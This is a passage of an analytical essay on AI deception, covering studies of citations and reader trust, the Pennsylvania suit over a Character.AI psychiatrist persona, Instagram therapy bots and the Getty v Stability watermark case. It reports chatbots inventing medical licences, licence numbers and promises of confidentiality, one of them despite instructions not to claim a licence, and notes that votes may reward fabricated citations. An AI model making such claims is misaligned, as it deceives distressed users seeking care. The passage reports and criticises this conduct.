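A reader can be wrong about some of these inferences and right about others. If the paper doesn't exist, the model can't have consulted it and the paper can't support the advice, but the advice may still be correct. If the paper exists but doesn't support the advice, the model may still have read it. A model without search can also cite a real paper that supports its claim, having learned the reference from other papers' bibliographies. The reader is then wrong only in believing that the model consulted the paper.

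Most experiments measure how much people trust an answer, or which of two answers they prefer. Trust is closest to believing that the answer is true, and a reader can trust an answer without considering whether its source exists.

The evidence that people take a citation to mean the model consulted the source comes mainly from interviews. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked 16 people to answer questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud. One said that a citation implies the chatbot is giving this information "because it came from this source". Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight chatbot users. One said that a link makes it seem as if "they actually went in and did research", and apparently still had this impression after following chatbots' links to websites that didn't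 exist. These two remarks show that some people make this inference, but not how common it is.

### Do citations raise trust?

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten of their own questions and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Depending on their group, participants saw zero, one or five citations. Some of those who saw citations got links to relevant web pages, and the rest got random links taken from earlier participants' questions. Each citation was a bracketed number that showed its web address only when the participant moved the mouse over it.

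Answers had an average rating of 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one citation and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not statistically significant, so having a citation at all seems to have mattered more than the number of citations.

Ding and colleagues have only weak evidence for the further claim in their abstract that the increase in trust "held true even when the citations were random". In a regression that adjusts for demographics, having citations raised trust by 0.394 points, and random citations lowered it by 0.268 points compared with relevant ones. Random citations therefore raised trust by an estimated 0.394 − 0.268 = 0.126 points compared with no citations. The paper doesn't report a significance test for this difference. A rough calculation from the group sizes gives it a standard error of about 0.1, so it could easily be chance.

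The experiment's only direct comparison of random citations with none is limited to random citations that participants checked. Those answers averaged 7.55, not significantly below the 7.73 for answers without citations. The experiment therefore supports the claim that citations raise trust when relevant and random ones are pooled, but it doesn't establish that random citations alone do.

The lower trust in answers with random links is also puzzling, because participants rarely checked the links. Of the 197 people who saw citations, 83 hovered over at least one, but in only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (9.8%). In the rest, the bracketed numbers looked the same whether the links were relevant or random. If the whole 0.268-point difference came from the checked answers, random links must have lowered trust in those answers by about 2.7 points. Checked answers with random links averaged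 7.55, so checked answers with relevant links would have needed an average above 10, the top of the scale.

Ding and colleagues looked for but didn't find the fall in trust that would occur if participants checked one random link and then distrusted all later answers. Part of the difference may be chance. Each participant saw only one kind of link, and the regression treats ten ratings from one person as if they came from ten people, which makes every result look more certain than it is.

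This problem affects the main finding too, but a much larger experiment had a similar result. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 US adults nine answers from Google's AI Overviews, on subjects such as gun control, inflation and vaccines. Participants rated each answer on a seven-point scale for five qualities, including accuracy and completeness, and the average rating was the measure of trust. People who saw references trusted the answers 0.09 points more than people who saw the same text without them. The effect was small but remained significant (p = 0.03) when Li and Aral tested it by reshuffling participants among the groups.

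Li and Aral also came closer than Ding and colleagues to testing false references. For seven of the nine answers, they made a second version with one bad reference, either a broken link (five answers) or a link to an irrelevant page (two). Participants who saw references got the altered version of three answers. They trusted these answers 0.02 points less, not a significant difference, and were about as willing to share them with a friend. The estimate is precise enough to make a fall in trust of more than about 0.05 points unlikely. People who saw references also spent about six seconds longer on each answer, but Li and Aral found no sign that they noticed the bad ones, despite a warning at the start that some of the information might be fictitious.

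This comparison leaves out two answers because Google's originals were already faulty. When asked about government policy to fight inflation, Google's system included measures against *deflation* and cited a real article about how governments fight deflation.

Li and Aral conclude that references raise trust even when they are "hallucinated, invalid or broken". Their experiment found this for an answer with one bad link whose other references worked, so it doesn't show whether trust would also rise if every reference were false, or if the false one named a plausible-sounding paper.

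### When readers open the sources

Citations can also make people trust an answer less. In their main experiment, Kim and colleagues gave 308 people eight difficult factual questions, each with two possible answers, along with a response to each from a fictional model called Theta. Theta was right half the time. Half of its responses came with three clickable sources, and half came with an explanation. The table shows how often participants' final answers matched Theta's.

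| Theta's response | Without sources | With sources |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, no explanation | 67.2% | 73.4% |
| Correct, with explanation | 78.2% | 79.9% |
| Wrong, no explanation | 78.2% | 68.2% |
| Wrong, with explanation | 82.8% | 76.9% |

Sources made people more likely to accept correct answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. (Agreement with wrong answers was high throughout because Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that most people get wrong.)

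The sources could have this effect because they were real, relevant and mostly accurate. One question was whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Theta's wrong answer was yes, but a reader could work out from the population figures in its sources that the share is about half. In written comments, 45 participants said they had rejected Theta's answer when it conflicted with the sources.

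Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer only 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who saw sources but didn't click. Clicking may not explain the whole gap, since people who click are probably more careful in other ways.

Sources also made people more confident in their answers. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, participants' average confidence in their own final answer was 4.92 out of 7 without sources and 5.43 with them. Some of the confident participants had looked at the sources and corrected Theta, but only 31.8% of those given sources answered correctly, so much of the confidence was misplaced.

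A fabricated citation can't correct an answer in this way. At best, it makes readers suspicious when they look for the paper and can't find it. Those who don't look will see the citation only as a sign that the answer was researched. Kim and colleagues expect that broken or worthless links wouldn't help people judge answers and might make wrong answers look more trustworthy.

### Which answers people prefer

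In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) analysed about 12,000 votes from a public website where users ask a question, see answers from two anonymous models with web search, and choose the one they prefer. Users tended to choose answers with more citations.

For about 800 conversations, they also used a language model to judge whether each cited page supported the claim next to it, contradicted it or was irrelevant to it. They then estimated how the number of each kind of citation predicted the vote. The coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones, while contradicting citations had no significant effect. If two answers are otherwise equally likely to win, adding one standard deviation more supporting citations to one of them raises its chance of winning to 1/(1 + e^−0.29), or about 57%. The same increase in irrelevant citations also raises it to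 about 57%.

This suggests that voters didn't distinguish between citations that supported a claim and irrelevant ones. But as Miroyan and colleagues stress, the analysis is correlational. Answers with many citations may also have other qualities that people like, such as covering more of the question.

A preference for answers with more links also doesn't show that users think the links prove anything, since they may choose those answers because they offer more to read. Such preferences could still encourage fabrication, because developers train models on votes like these, and a model gets the same reward whether a citation fooled the voter or the voter merely liked the look of it.

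Researchers seem to be more discriminating. *SciArena* (2025) describes a similar website for scientific questions, where 102 researchers cast 20,832 votes. All had published at least two peer-reviewed papers and completed an hour of training. The number of citations had a coefficient of 0.039, compared with 0.209 among Search Arena's public voters. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.155, and irrelevant or contradicting ones had −0.154, so bad citations counted against an answer about as much as good ones counted for it.

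Expertise may not explain this, because the two websites also differ in other ways. SciArena's questions were all about scientific literature, its answers had a standard format, and its analysis grouped irrelevant and contradicting citations together. A fair test would show the same answers to experts and lay readers.

In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 12,249 of the SciArena comparisons, adjusting for the answers' length and content. An answer with one standard deviation more citations was 3.5 percentage points less likely to win, while one whose citations were spread over a wider range of sources was 1.8 points more likely to win. In a second, much smaller set of comparisons, voters with PhD-level training penalised answers whose numbered citations didn't match the reference list, a fault readers can spot without opening any of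 the sources.

By contrast, *OmniScientist* (2025) reports that voters on another platform consistently preferred literature reviews with more citations, and that a review with far more citations than its rival almost always won. The task probably explains some of this preference, because five references are too few for a literature review, whereas an answer to a narrow question may need only one.

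Hou and colleagues also gave the SciArena pairs to four language models acting as judges, a common substitute for human raters. The models couldn't open the sources, but they favoured answers with a wide range of sources more strongly than the researchers who rated the pairs. The same increase in range made an answer 5.2 to 7.5 points more likely to win with the models, depending on the judge, and 1.8 points more likely with the researchers. An invented but varied reference list might do well with an automated judge, but Hou and colleagues didn't test this.

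### When readers learn whether the answer is right

Warren and colleagues followed their interviews with a survey and an experiment. In the survey of 1,000 US adults who use AI at least monthly, 94.7% said they check some answers but not all, and 14 people said they always check. Reviewing the chatbot's sources was one of the most common ways of checking. These answers are compatible with the low rates of checking in the experiments, since someone who looks at one source in twenty can truthfully say they sometimes check.

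Each of the experiment's 5,151 participants saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer, either right or wrong, about snake plant care, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Below the answer were source icons, an indication of the chatbot's confidence, both, or neither. Participants rated the answer's accuracy and their trust on five-point scales, then learned whether the answer was right and rated their trust again.

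At first, participants could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. On average, they rated the accuracy of right answers 3.78 and wrong ones 3.63, although the wrong answer about the drug recommended a starting dose five times too high. They trusted answers with source icons slightly more than answers with a confidence percentage, by 0.16 standard deviations, but not significantly more than answers with no indicator. Once participants knew whether the answer was right, they trusted right answers 1.94 standard deviations more than wrong ones, and the differences between indicators were no longer significant.

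Sources may still have a lasting influence. The second screen told participants directly whether the answer was right, so they no longer needed the icons as a clue. Chatbot users seldom get such feedback. If a pharmacist confirmed the advice about grapefruit juice, the user might well go on believing the imaginary paper exists, perhaps more firmly than before. Warren and colleagues didn't ask about such beliefs.

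### Why the results differ

The five main studies differ in the sources people saw and in what the researchers recorded.

| Study | Sources that readers saw | What the researchers recorded | Closest inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | Relevant or random links | Trust in the answer | Truth |
| Li and Aral | Google's own references, sometimes with one bad link | Trust, and willingness to share | Truth |
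| Kim and colleagues | Real, relevant links | Whether people adopted the model's answer | Truth |
| Miroyan and colleagues | Web pages cited by search models | Which answer people preferred | None directly |
| Warren and colleagues | Icons in a screenshot | Perceived accuracy and trust | Truth |

The studies differ most in whether readers could learn anything new from the sources. Kim and colleagues attached accurate sources to wrong answers, so a reader who opened one could discover the error. Readers couldn't open the icons in Warren and colleagues' screenshots, and participants in Ding and colleagues' experiment didn't check the links in about 90% of the answers that had them. In both studies, the citations mostly worked as a signal of credibility. It would make sense for sources to reduce misplaced trust in Kim and colleagues' study and to raise trust slightly, or not at all, in the other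 two.

The type of question also matters. Kim and colleagues chose facts that most people get wrong, so participants had reason to look for help. Li and Aral asked about political controversies, on which many people already have an opinion, and found that references had no significant effect on trust for some topics, including gun control and immigration. Ding and colleagues let participants ask anything, including questions they could already answer.

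None of the five studies measured whether readers believed that a source existed or that the model had consulted it. In two of them, readers who believed the model had consulted its sources would have been wrong even when the citations were real and relevant. Ding and colleagues found their relevant links by searching the web after the model had written each answer, and Kim and colleagues added links from one AI system to text from another. A real, relevant citation can therefore mislead people about how a model reached its answer.

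### Invented papers and expert readers

The experiments that come closest to testing fabricated citations used broken, irrelevant or random links. A reader who opens a random link sees at once that it is about something else, but an invented reference looks relevant. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) describes such references as made, in effect, to pass a reader's checks. To find out that the grapefruit paper is invented, the user has to search for its title, find nothing, and conclude that the paper doesn't exist. Experiments with bad links may therefore underestimate how often invented papers go unnoticed.

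A link isn't much reassurance either. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) summarises earlier research in which 18% of fabricated citations came with a link, compared with 5% of real ones. A reader who took a link as proof that a citation was real would have done worse than chance with those older models, though current systems with search may behave quite differently.

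Evidence about experts is mostly indirect. *GhostCite* (2026) surveyed researchers about how they check references and analysed 94 responses. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* gives figures from what appears to be the same survey. In it, 87% of researchers said they always verify citations from AI, yet 42% said they copy ready-made reference entries without checking, and 77% of reviewers said they don't check references thoroughly. Experts may be better than other people at recognising a false reference, but they don't always check closely enough to do so.

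Li and Aral found that, among the general public, references raised trust more for people without a college degree than for people with one, and more for people outside the technology industry than for those in it. This fits the idea that readers with less background rely more on visible signs of research. But Li and Aral pooled answers that had good references with answers that had bad ones, so the comparison doesn't show who is better at noticing a false reference.

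A more direct experiment would give specialists and lay readers the same correct advice with a real supporting paper, a real but irrelevant one, an invented one or none. Researchers would then ask them separately whether the paper exists, whether the model consulted it, whether it supports the advice and whether the advice is right. The answers about existence would show what share of reasonable readers would be misled, which is the measure needed to apply the FTC's standard. Finally, the researchers could tell readers that the paper was invented, without saying whether the advice was correct, and ask what they would now do. If many readers who had been ready to drink the juice decided to ask a pharmacist first, the reference was material to their choice, even though the advice was right.

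## When a chatbot claims a professional licence, does a disclaimer undo the claim?

The user in the grapefruit example gets a false reference in an answer about something else. Someone who asks a chatbot "are you licensed?" is asking about the credential itself, so a false answer is harder to excuse as a habit of style. But on sites where people chat with invented characters, the screen may also show a notice that the whole conversation is fiction. Character Technologies, which runs the chat site Character.AI, relies on such notices in its defence against the state of Pennsylvania.

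### The Pennsylvania case

Character.AI users have made over 18 million characters for other users to chat with. On 1 May 2026, Pennsylvania's medical board sued the company over one called Emilie. The allegations come from the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026).

A state investigator in Harrisburg opened a free account, created a character to chat as, and searched for "psychiatry". He chose Emilie from the many results, a character whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." He wrote that he had been feeling sad, empty, tired all the time and unmotivated. Emilie mentioned depression and asked whether he wanted to book an assessment.

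He asked whether Emilie could do the assessment herself, to see if medication might help. The character replied, "Well technically, I could. It's within my remit as a Doctor." It also claimed a medical degree from Imperial College London, seven years of practice and full registration with Britain's General Medical Council. When he asked about a licence in Pennsylvania, it claimed to have one, mentioned "a stint in Philadelphia", and gave the number PS306189. According to the complaint, that is not a valid Pennsylvania medical licence number.

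Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act forbids practising medicine, or offering to, without a licence, and the board can seek an injunction without showing that anybody was hurt. Roee Amir, Vardit Ravitsky and Glenn Cohen point out in the Petrie-Flom Center's *The Limits of Unauthorized-Practice in Regulating Mental Health AI* that the state doesn't allege any injury or contend that Emilie's replies were clinically wrong. Governor Josh Shapiro went further in public remarks published by the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania, calling the licence number "bogus" and the information the chatbot gave "really dangerous".

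Character.AI declined to discuss the lawsuit but gave NPR a general defence, reported in Michigan Public's *Pennsylvania sues Character.AI over claims chatbot posed as doctor* (2026). The company said its characters are user-created, fictional and meant for entertainment. It also said that every chat carries prominent disclaimers that a character isn't a real person and that users should treat everything it says as fiction. Other notices, it said, tell users not to rely on characters for professional advice. The law firm Dechert describes the resulting legal argument that a user who has been told an interaction is fictional can't reasonably claim to have relied on it.

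The state hasn't directly addressed this point in its public statements. Al Schmidt, who heads the Department of State, told reporters only that you may not "hold yourself out as a licensed medical professional without proper credentials". Under the Act, though, it may not matter whether any user relied on the claim, if the offence is offering to practise without a licence and the board needn't show an injury. The company could still argue that a character labelled as fiction doesn't hold itself out as a doctor.

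The state wants a preliminary injunction, according to the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Shapiro Administration Sues Character.AI*, but no ruling had been reported by early December 2026. The company had announced a Chapter 11 bankruptcy filing on 12 October in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), citing "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". US bankruptcy law pauses most lawsuits against a company but generally not a government's enforcement of its regulations, so the filing doesn't by itself end the case.

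The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that two days later, 40 attorneys general asked the bankruptcy court to protect children and consumers in any sale. A firm called Smirks and Pangs Acquisition then won the auction for the platform with a bid of over $32 million, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The court scheduled a hearing on the sale for 7 and 8 December. Because the buyer plans to keep the site running, an injunction would have little practical effect unless it also bound the new owner.

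### Therapists on Instagram

Journalists had found the same behaviour on another platform a year earlier. 404 Media's *Instagram's AI Chatbots Lie About Being Licensed Therapists*, published in April 2025, describes a reporter's tests of therapy chatbots that users had made with Meta's AI Studio. The reporter told one chatbot about being severely depressed and asked whether it was a licensed therapist. It replied that it was a licensed psychologist, and when asked for credentials it listed a doctorate, a board certification and over ten years of experience. It gave the licence number LP94372 and offered to guide the reporter through verifying it with a licensing board.

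That offer is hard to defend as ordinary fiction, which doesn't send its audience to a real public register. A user who checked the register would presumably find no such licence, but the offer might reassure some users enough that they never check.

Over several weeks, most of the therapy bots that the reporter pressed for credentials, including some the reporter had made, invented them. 404 Media's *AI Therapy Bots Are Conducting 'Illegal Behavior,' Digital Rights Organizations Say* reports on a June 2025 complaint to the FTC involving a therapy bot that the Consumer Federation of America (CFA) built on Meta's platform and instructed not to claim a licence. The bot still claimed to be licensed in North Carolina, said it was working on a licence in Florida, and gave a fake licence number when asked.

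By then Meta had changed its safeguards so that chatbots answered questions about licensed therapists with a script saying they were not licensed. The fix was crude, since unrelated characters also gave the script whenever someone mentioned a "licensed therapist", but it suggests that a company can block the most explicit claims if it wants to.

The testers sought out therapy bots and pressed them for details. Their results therefore show that false licence claims were easy to get, but the results are weak evidence of how often ordinary users received them.

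### Is the user still inside the fiction?

A false statement inside a fiction that both sides recognise misleads nobody. Someone improvising a hospital drama with Emilie may ask whether she is licensed and want her to say yes. Her yes would be a performative assertion, which Anthropic's constitution exempts from its honesty rules. But a worried person who has stopped playing may ask the question in the same words.

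Suppose an actor is playing a doctor, and an audience member with chest pains stops him in the foyer to ask whether he really is one. If he says yes, the programme listing him as an actor doesn't excuse him. If she had shouted the question during an improvised scene, his yes would have been part of the show. A chatbot conversation happens entirely in one window, so only what the user writes can mark the end of the role-play.

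In the Emilie conversation, those clues conflicted. Real patients describe symptoms like the investigator's, and asking about a licence in one's home state has an obvious practical use. But the character's description cast every user as a patient, so a sad patient fit the scene, and the investigator was himself chatting through a character. He was testing the site, and was neither a sincere patient nor a willing player.

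If a model can't tell whether a user is playing or needs a doctor, it would do better to explain that Emilie is an invented character with no medical licence, and then offer to go on with the scene. Breaking character spoils the mood for a sentence or two if the user is playing, but staying in character may lead someone who needs a doctor to put off seeing one.

Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should never deny being an AI to someone who directly and sincerely asks, whatever persona it is playing. A claim to a medical licence implies much the same denial, because only people can hold one. California's attorney general made that point in a January 2025 advisory, which Alston & Bird's *Your AI Therapist May Need a Lawyer* (2026) quotes.

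### Who is deceiving whom?

On the traditional definition, Emilie's answer was deception only if the model had the information that the claim was false and aimed to make the investigator believe the claim. The first condition is easier to meet here than with a citation. A model may fail to recall whether an obscure paper exists, but it can work out from common knowledge that a chatbot has no medical licence.

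The aim is harder to establish. A model playing a psychiatrist will claim a psychiatrist's qualifications whether or not anyone believes them, much as an actor does. Ward and colleagues' test for intention would help here. If the model gave the same licence number to a user who had just written "I know you're fictional, but carry on", the number would probably be part of the role. But if it gave numbers mainly to users who seemed doubtful, the role alone would be a poor explanation.

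Effect-based definitions have a different problem, because the investigator presumably didn't believe Emilie. The FTC's standard avoids this because a practice need only be *likely* to mislead reasonable people. Someone who searches for "psychiatry" at a bad time in their life might well believe a character that answers a direct question with a licence number. According to the complaint, Emilie had about 45,500 user interactions by 17 April 2026, but that figure doesn't show how many users asked about a licence or how many thought they were talking to a doctor.

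Taylor and Bergen's definition, which counts help in following instructions as the benefit, gives the strangest results. Claiming a licence helps a model follow an instruction to be a psychiatrist, so Emilie's answer could be deceptive when a user believes it. The CFA's bot broke its instructions by claiming a licence, which makes it look less deceptive than Emilie, although either would have misled a patient equally. This is a good reason not to let the persona's instructions decide whether an answer was deceptive.

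They matter more for deciding whom to blame. Whoever created Emilie wrote that she was a doctor of psychiatry, but probably didn't plan for a question about Pennsylvania. The model probably made up the licence number and the time in Philadelphia by itself. There is less doubt about the CFA's bot, because its maker had ruled out the claim.

Alston & Bird say it is an open legal question how far a platform must go to prevent user-made personas from claiming licences. Pennsylvania says the company itself practises medicine unlawfully when it allows a character to pose as a licensed doctor. That seems fairer than putting all the blame on the character's creator. The company chose the model, controls its safeguards and shows the character to strangers, who know much less about how it was made than its creator does.

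### What a disclaimer can correct

Character.AI's notices each correct a different belief. A user who reads that Emilie isn't a real person may still think a clinic supervises her. The warning against relying on characters for professional advice resembles the small print on genuine health websites, so a user may take it for ordinary legal caution. The notice that everything is fiction contradicts the licence claim, but it appears in every chat, whereas Emilie makes the claim in reply to the user's own question and gives a licence number.

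In its 1983 statement on deception, the US Federal Trade Commission warned that pro forma disclaimers may not cure a deceptive message. Character.AI also undercut its own notices. According to 404 Media, one of its chatbots was named "Therapist: I'm a licensed CBT therapist" (CBT is cognitive behavioural therapy) and had exchanged 46 million messages by June 2025. The company's terms prohibited users from seeking to provide medical advice, and the Consumer Federation of America argued that promoting such characters despite those terms was itself deceptive.

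Finding out how many people believe the notices would take direct evidence, since evidence from other settings helps only a little. Li and Aral's warning about fictitious information didn't seem to make readers more alert, but those readers were looking at search answers. People who come to a site for role-play may find it much easier to remember that a character is invented. Even if the company is right about most of its users, it could be wrong about a distressed minority, and that might be enough for a finding of deception under the FTC's standard.

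The notices also leave some false beliefs uncorrected. The Instagram bot that claimed to be a psychologist promised that everything the reporter discussed with it was "completely confidential". In its complaint, the CFA objected that Meta's and Character.AI's privacy policies let the companies use conversations to train AI systems and target advertisements. Adults' chat histories on Character.AI are also due to pass to the new owner along with the platform. A user who believes a bot is a licensed psychologist has good reason to believe its promise of confidentiality too, since real psychologists have such a duty, and a warning about professional advice doesn't correct that belief.

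### Laws on implied licences

Pennsylvania used a law written for human impostors. Other states have passed laws aimed at AI, and members of Congress have proposed one.

| Measure | What it restricts | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California AB 489 | AI systems using terms that falsely imply a health care licence | Law |
| Tennessee statute | AI systems using mental health titles | Law |
| Oregon statute | AI systems using nursing titles | Law |
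| Federal CHATBOT Act | Companies implying that a chatbot is licensed in a covered profession, such as health care, law or accounting | Introduced in March 2026 |

These measures apply to the claim itself, so a regulator does not have to prove what the model intended. The FTC would enforce the CHATBOT Act, and affected individuals could also sue under it.

Under the version of a New York bill that the state senate passed in May 2026, operators could not escape liability by telling users that they are talking to a non-human system, according to Dechert, and penalties could reach $15,000 a day. That would rule out a defence based on the notice that a character isn't a real person. It would less clearly rule out a defence based on the notice that everything is fiction, because someone can know that Emilie is software and still not realise that her qualifications are invented.

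Amir, Ravitsky and Cohen expect cases like Emilie's to be a small share of those regulators will face. Companies already have strong reasons to stop their chatbots from claiming licences, and many publish disclaimers. The terms of the mental health app Wysa, for instance, state that it doesn't provide medical advice or diagnoses. The three see blunt claims to medical credentials as design mistakes that companies will probably fix, particularly now that a medical board has gone to court over them.

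This is plausible for an app with one carefully written persona, but less so for a site with millions of characters written by strangers. Campaigners complained about Character.AI's "licensed" therapists in June 2025, and Emilie was still on the site the following April. The CFA's experiment showed that instructing a chatbot not to claim a licence may not stop it from doing so.

Even so, the Petrie-Flom Center essay is probably right that the harder cases involve no licence claim at all. Psychiatrists and therapists treat people largely through conversation. A chatbot that never mentions a qualification can ask about someone's sleep and mood, suggest that they are depressed and take them through a course of exercises. A ban on false titles wouldn't apply to it, and a notice that it isn't a doctor would be true. Because it asks the questions competently, users might still assume that someone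 with medical training had checked the answers.

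## What does a copied watermark, signature or seal say about origin?

Emilie answered a question by saying she had a licence. A watermark on a generated picture is harder to call a claim, because nobody asked for it and the model drew it the same way it drew the rest of the picture.

People can read a copied watermark as a *trace*, which is evidence of how the picture came about, or as a *claim* about who made or owns it. A Getty Images watermark on a Stable Diffusion picture is good evidence that the model was trained on Getty's pictures, but it is false as a claim that Getty made this one.

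### How a model learns a watermark

Much of the public evidence comes from *Getty Images v Stability AI*, a London trial in which Getty sued the company behind Stable Diffusion. The High Court judgment, Smith (2025), records wide agreement between the two sides' technical experts.

The experts agreed that the model draws the watermark because some of its training images carried it. A model can memorise a whole picture if the training data contains enough copies, and the experts cited research that found this with 200 to 3,000 copies. To learn a watermark separately from any one picture, the model probably has to process the same mark on many different pictures with different captions. If only one heavily duplicated picture had carried the mark, the model would have memorised the whole picture.

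A prompt can also produce an agency's watermark without mentioning the agency. "Vector art" often produced the watermark of iStock, a Getty-owned site that sells stock pictures and illustrations, and "news photo" sometimes produced Getty's own.

Genuine Getty watermarks have the photographer's name under the agency's. In the generated versions, the agency's name was sometimes nearly perfect while the photographer's was a smudge. This is probably because the agency's name was the same on every training picture and the photographer's varied.

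The scrawls that image models put in the corners of paintings probably have a similar cause. Many painters sign in a corner, but each signature is different, so a model can learn that a scrawl belongs there without learning anyone's name. If a user requests the style of a painter whose work was common in the training data, the scrawl may look more like that painter's signature. An illegible scrawl doesn't identify a painter, but a viewer may still take it as a sign that a person painted the picture.

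Even a perfect copy of a painter's signature wouldn't be a signature in the legal sense, because a painter who has never seen the picture hasn't authenticated it. In a part of the judgment about Getty's contracts with photographers, Smith notes that a signature's main function is to show that someone intends to authenticate a document. Clicking a button labelled "I Accept" can therefore count as signing.

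### What the trace is evidence of

A model that had never been trained on images with Getty's watermark would almost certainly not draw the agency's name in a grey box, so even one clear example is strong evidence that the training data included such images. Many Reddit users correctly concluded this, and one wrote that Stable Diffusion looked as if it "was trained on watermarked images".

The watermark doesn't show how the marked pictures got into the training data. In March 2023, someone in a Stability staff chat blamed one stray Getty watermark on people copying the agency's pictures to Pinterest. The mark also doesn't show that a particular output copies a particular photograph. A model that never draws the watermark may still have been trained on Getty's photographs, since a developer can remove marked copies and leave unmarked ones in.

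Stability's support team told one customer that the model was "thinking" it should attempt to add a watermark. "Thinking" is an informal word for reproducing a statistical pattern. Nothing in the trial evidence suggests that the model represented what a watermark is for or what a viewer would conclude from one.

The mark also brought no obvious benefit to anyone. Fabricated citations may persist because some readers reward answers that have sources, but users found the watermarks annoying and swapped tips on how to avoid them. A copied watermark therefore isn't deception under definitions that require an aim or a benefit. It could be deception under Tarsney's definition, which requires only a tendency to mislead. The court had to decide a similar question.

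### Which versions infringed

Getty dropped much of its case near the end of the trial, partly because it had no evidence that Stability had trained the model in the UK. It kept a claim that the watermarks infringed its trade marks, which didn't require proof that anyone meant to mislead.

For each version of the model and each mark, Getty had to show that at least one user in the UK had probably received a picture with that mark on it. It then had to show that the mark in the picture was either identical to its own and used for identical goods or services, or similar enough to be likely to confuse people.

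| Version of Stable Diffusion | iStock mark | Getty Images mark |
|---|---|---|
| 1.x (2022) | Infringed | No infringement found |
| 2.x (from late 2022) | Not infringed | Infringed by version 2.1 |
| XL and 1.6 (2023) | Not infringed | Not infringed |

The judge, Smith, found that the iStock marks from version 1.x were identical to the real one. The finding was based on a picture of spaceships that Getty's side had generated for the case, although *Getty Images v Stability AI*, a summary by the law firm CMS, describes it as a real-world example. Smith accepted the picture because ordinary users had also typed "vector art" and received iStock watermarks.

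The clearest Getty watermark that an ordinary user had received was on an image of a Japanese temple garden generated by version 2.1. The watermark seemed to read "imaiges", so it wasn't identical to the trade mark, but it was similar enough to confuse people.

The judge found that UK users of version 1.x had probably received Getty's own mark, so the table's entry for it doesn't mean those versions never drew it. But Getty hadn't argued about specific examples at the trial, and the judge refused to let it do so after she had circulated her draft judgment.

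There was little evidence of watermarks in output from the later versions, XL and 1.6. While developing XL, Stability's staff found so many watermarks that they called the problem a "blocker for launching", and they removed watermarked pictures from the training data. Getty's team later tried 2,600 times to get a watermark from XL and 1.6, using prompts designed to produce one, and failed every time. Other experiments for the case produced one watermark from XL and three from 1.6, but the prompts were Getty's own captions or reworded versions of them.

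Real users don't seem to write such prompts. In a sample of 10,000 prompts from users of these versions, only one matched a Getty caption of five words or more: "a flower in the middle of the desert". The judge therefore treated the four pictures as contrived. They show that the later versions could still produce the watermark, but not that anyone received one in ordinary use.

The trial didn't establish how common the watermarks were in any version. The experts thought Getty's prompts probably overestimated the rate, and Stability's test of 1,000 prompts, which produced no watermarks, probably underestimated it. Stability held more than 243 million pictures generated by users of DreamStudio, its image-making website, but Getty decided not to analyse them, apparently because of the cost.

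### Whom the watermark would mislead

Smith considered three groups of users: people who downloaded the model, software developers who used it through Stability's platform, and people who used DreamStudio. She expected all of them to be at least moderately attentive to their pictures.

She found that many DreamStudio users wouldn't know why a watermark had appeared. A significant proportion would read it as a claim that Getty had supplied the picture or had some business link with Stability.

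Most users in the two more technical groups would understand that the watermark came from the training data, and would be unlikely to think that Getty had supplied the picture. But the judge found that a significant proportion of them would still be misled into thinking that Getty had licensed its photographs for the training.

Stability argued that the distorted lettering would stop people from connecting the pictures with Getty. Sometimes it would, and Getty conceded that its claim couldn't cover the most blurred examples. Stability also argued that everyone knows watermarks exist to stop people using pictures they haven't paid for. The judge thought this counted against Stability, because a DreamStudio user might conclude that Getty had rights in the new picture.

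There was little direct evidence of confusion. The best example was a message that an American user sent to Getty in October 2022. The user had found a prompt that put an iStock watermark on well over half of the pictures it produced, and asked whether the pictures were legal to use and how Stable Diffusion licensed material from Getty. When told that the companies were not affiliated, the user replied, "I kind of assumed as much". Stability took this reply as proof that the user had never been misled, but the judge thought that writing to ask was enough to show confusion.

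Her reading is reasonable, but it is one person's informed judgement about users. Trade mark law lets a judge decide how an average consumer would react without a survey, so the finding doesn't measure what users believed.

### Why the company was responsible

Under UK trade mark law, a company "uses" a mark only through some active behaviour and control of its own. Stability said users had that control because they wrote the prompts. It compared itself to Google, which isn't liable merely because advertisers choose other companies' trade marks as search keywords.

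Getty's expert, Professor Farid, answered that someone painting in Photoshop controls every pixel, while someone using Stable Diffusion controls the request but loses control of what comes out after pushing the button. Stability's barrister eventually accepted that it was an overstatement to say the user was completely in control.

The judge concluded that only Stability had meaningful control over the watermarks, because it was responsible for the training data and could have removed the watermarked pictures. Users hadn't asked for the marks and didn't want them. She treated the marks as Stability's own commercial communication, so in law a company can make a false claim of origin through a picture its model generated, even if generating the picture doesn't count as a claim by the model.

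Version 1.x was an exception because a university research group had released it on its own web pages. Stability was liable for pictures made through its own services, but not for copies of the model that people downloaded from the group's pages. The model could produce the same watermark either way, but the company's liability depended on who had made the model available.

Getty lost its remaining copyright claim, which concerned the model, not the watermarks. Getty was due to take that claim to the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. It has also sued Stability's parent company in the United States.

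### Chatbots that name the wrong maker

Chatbots sometimes make a similar mistake in words. A user asks one who made it, and it names a rival company.

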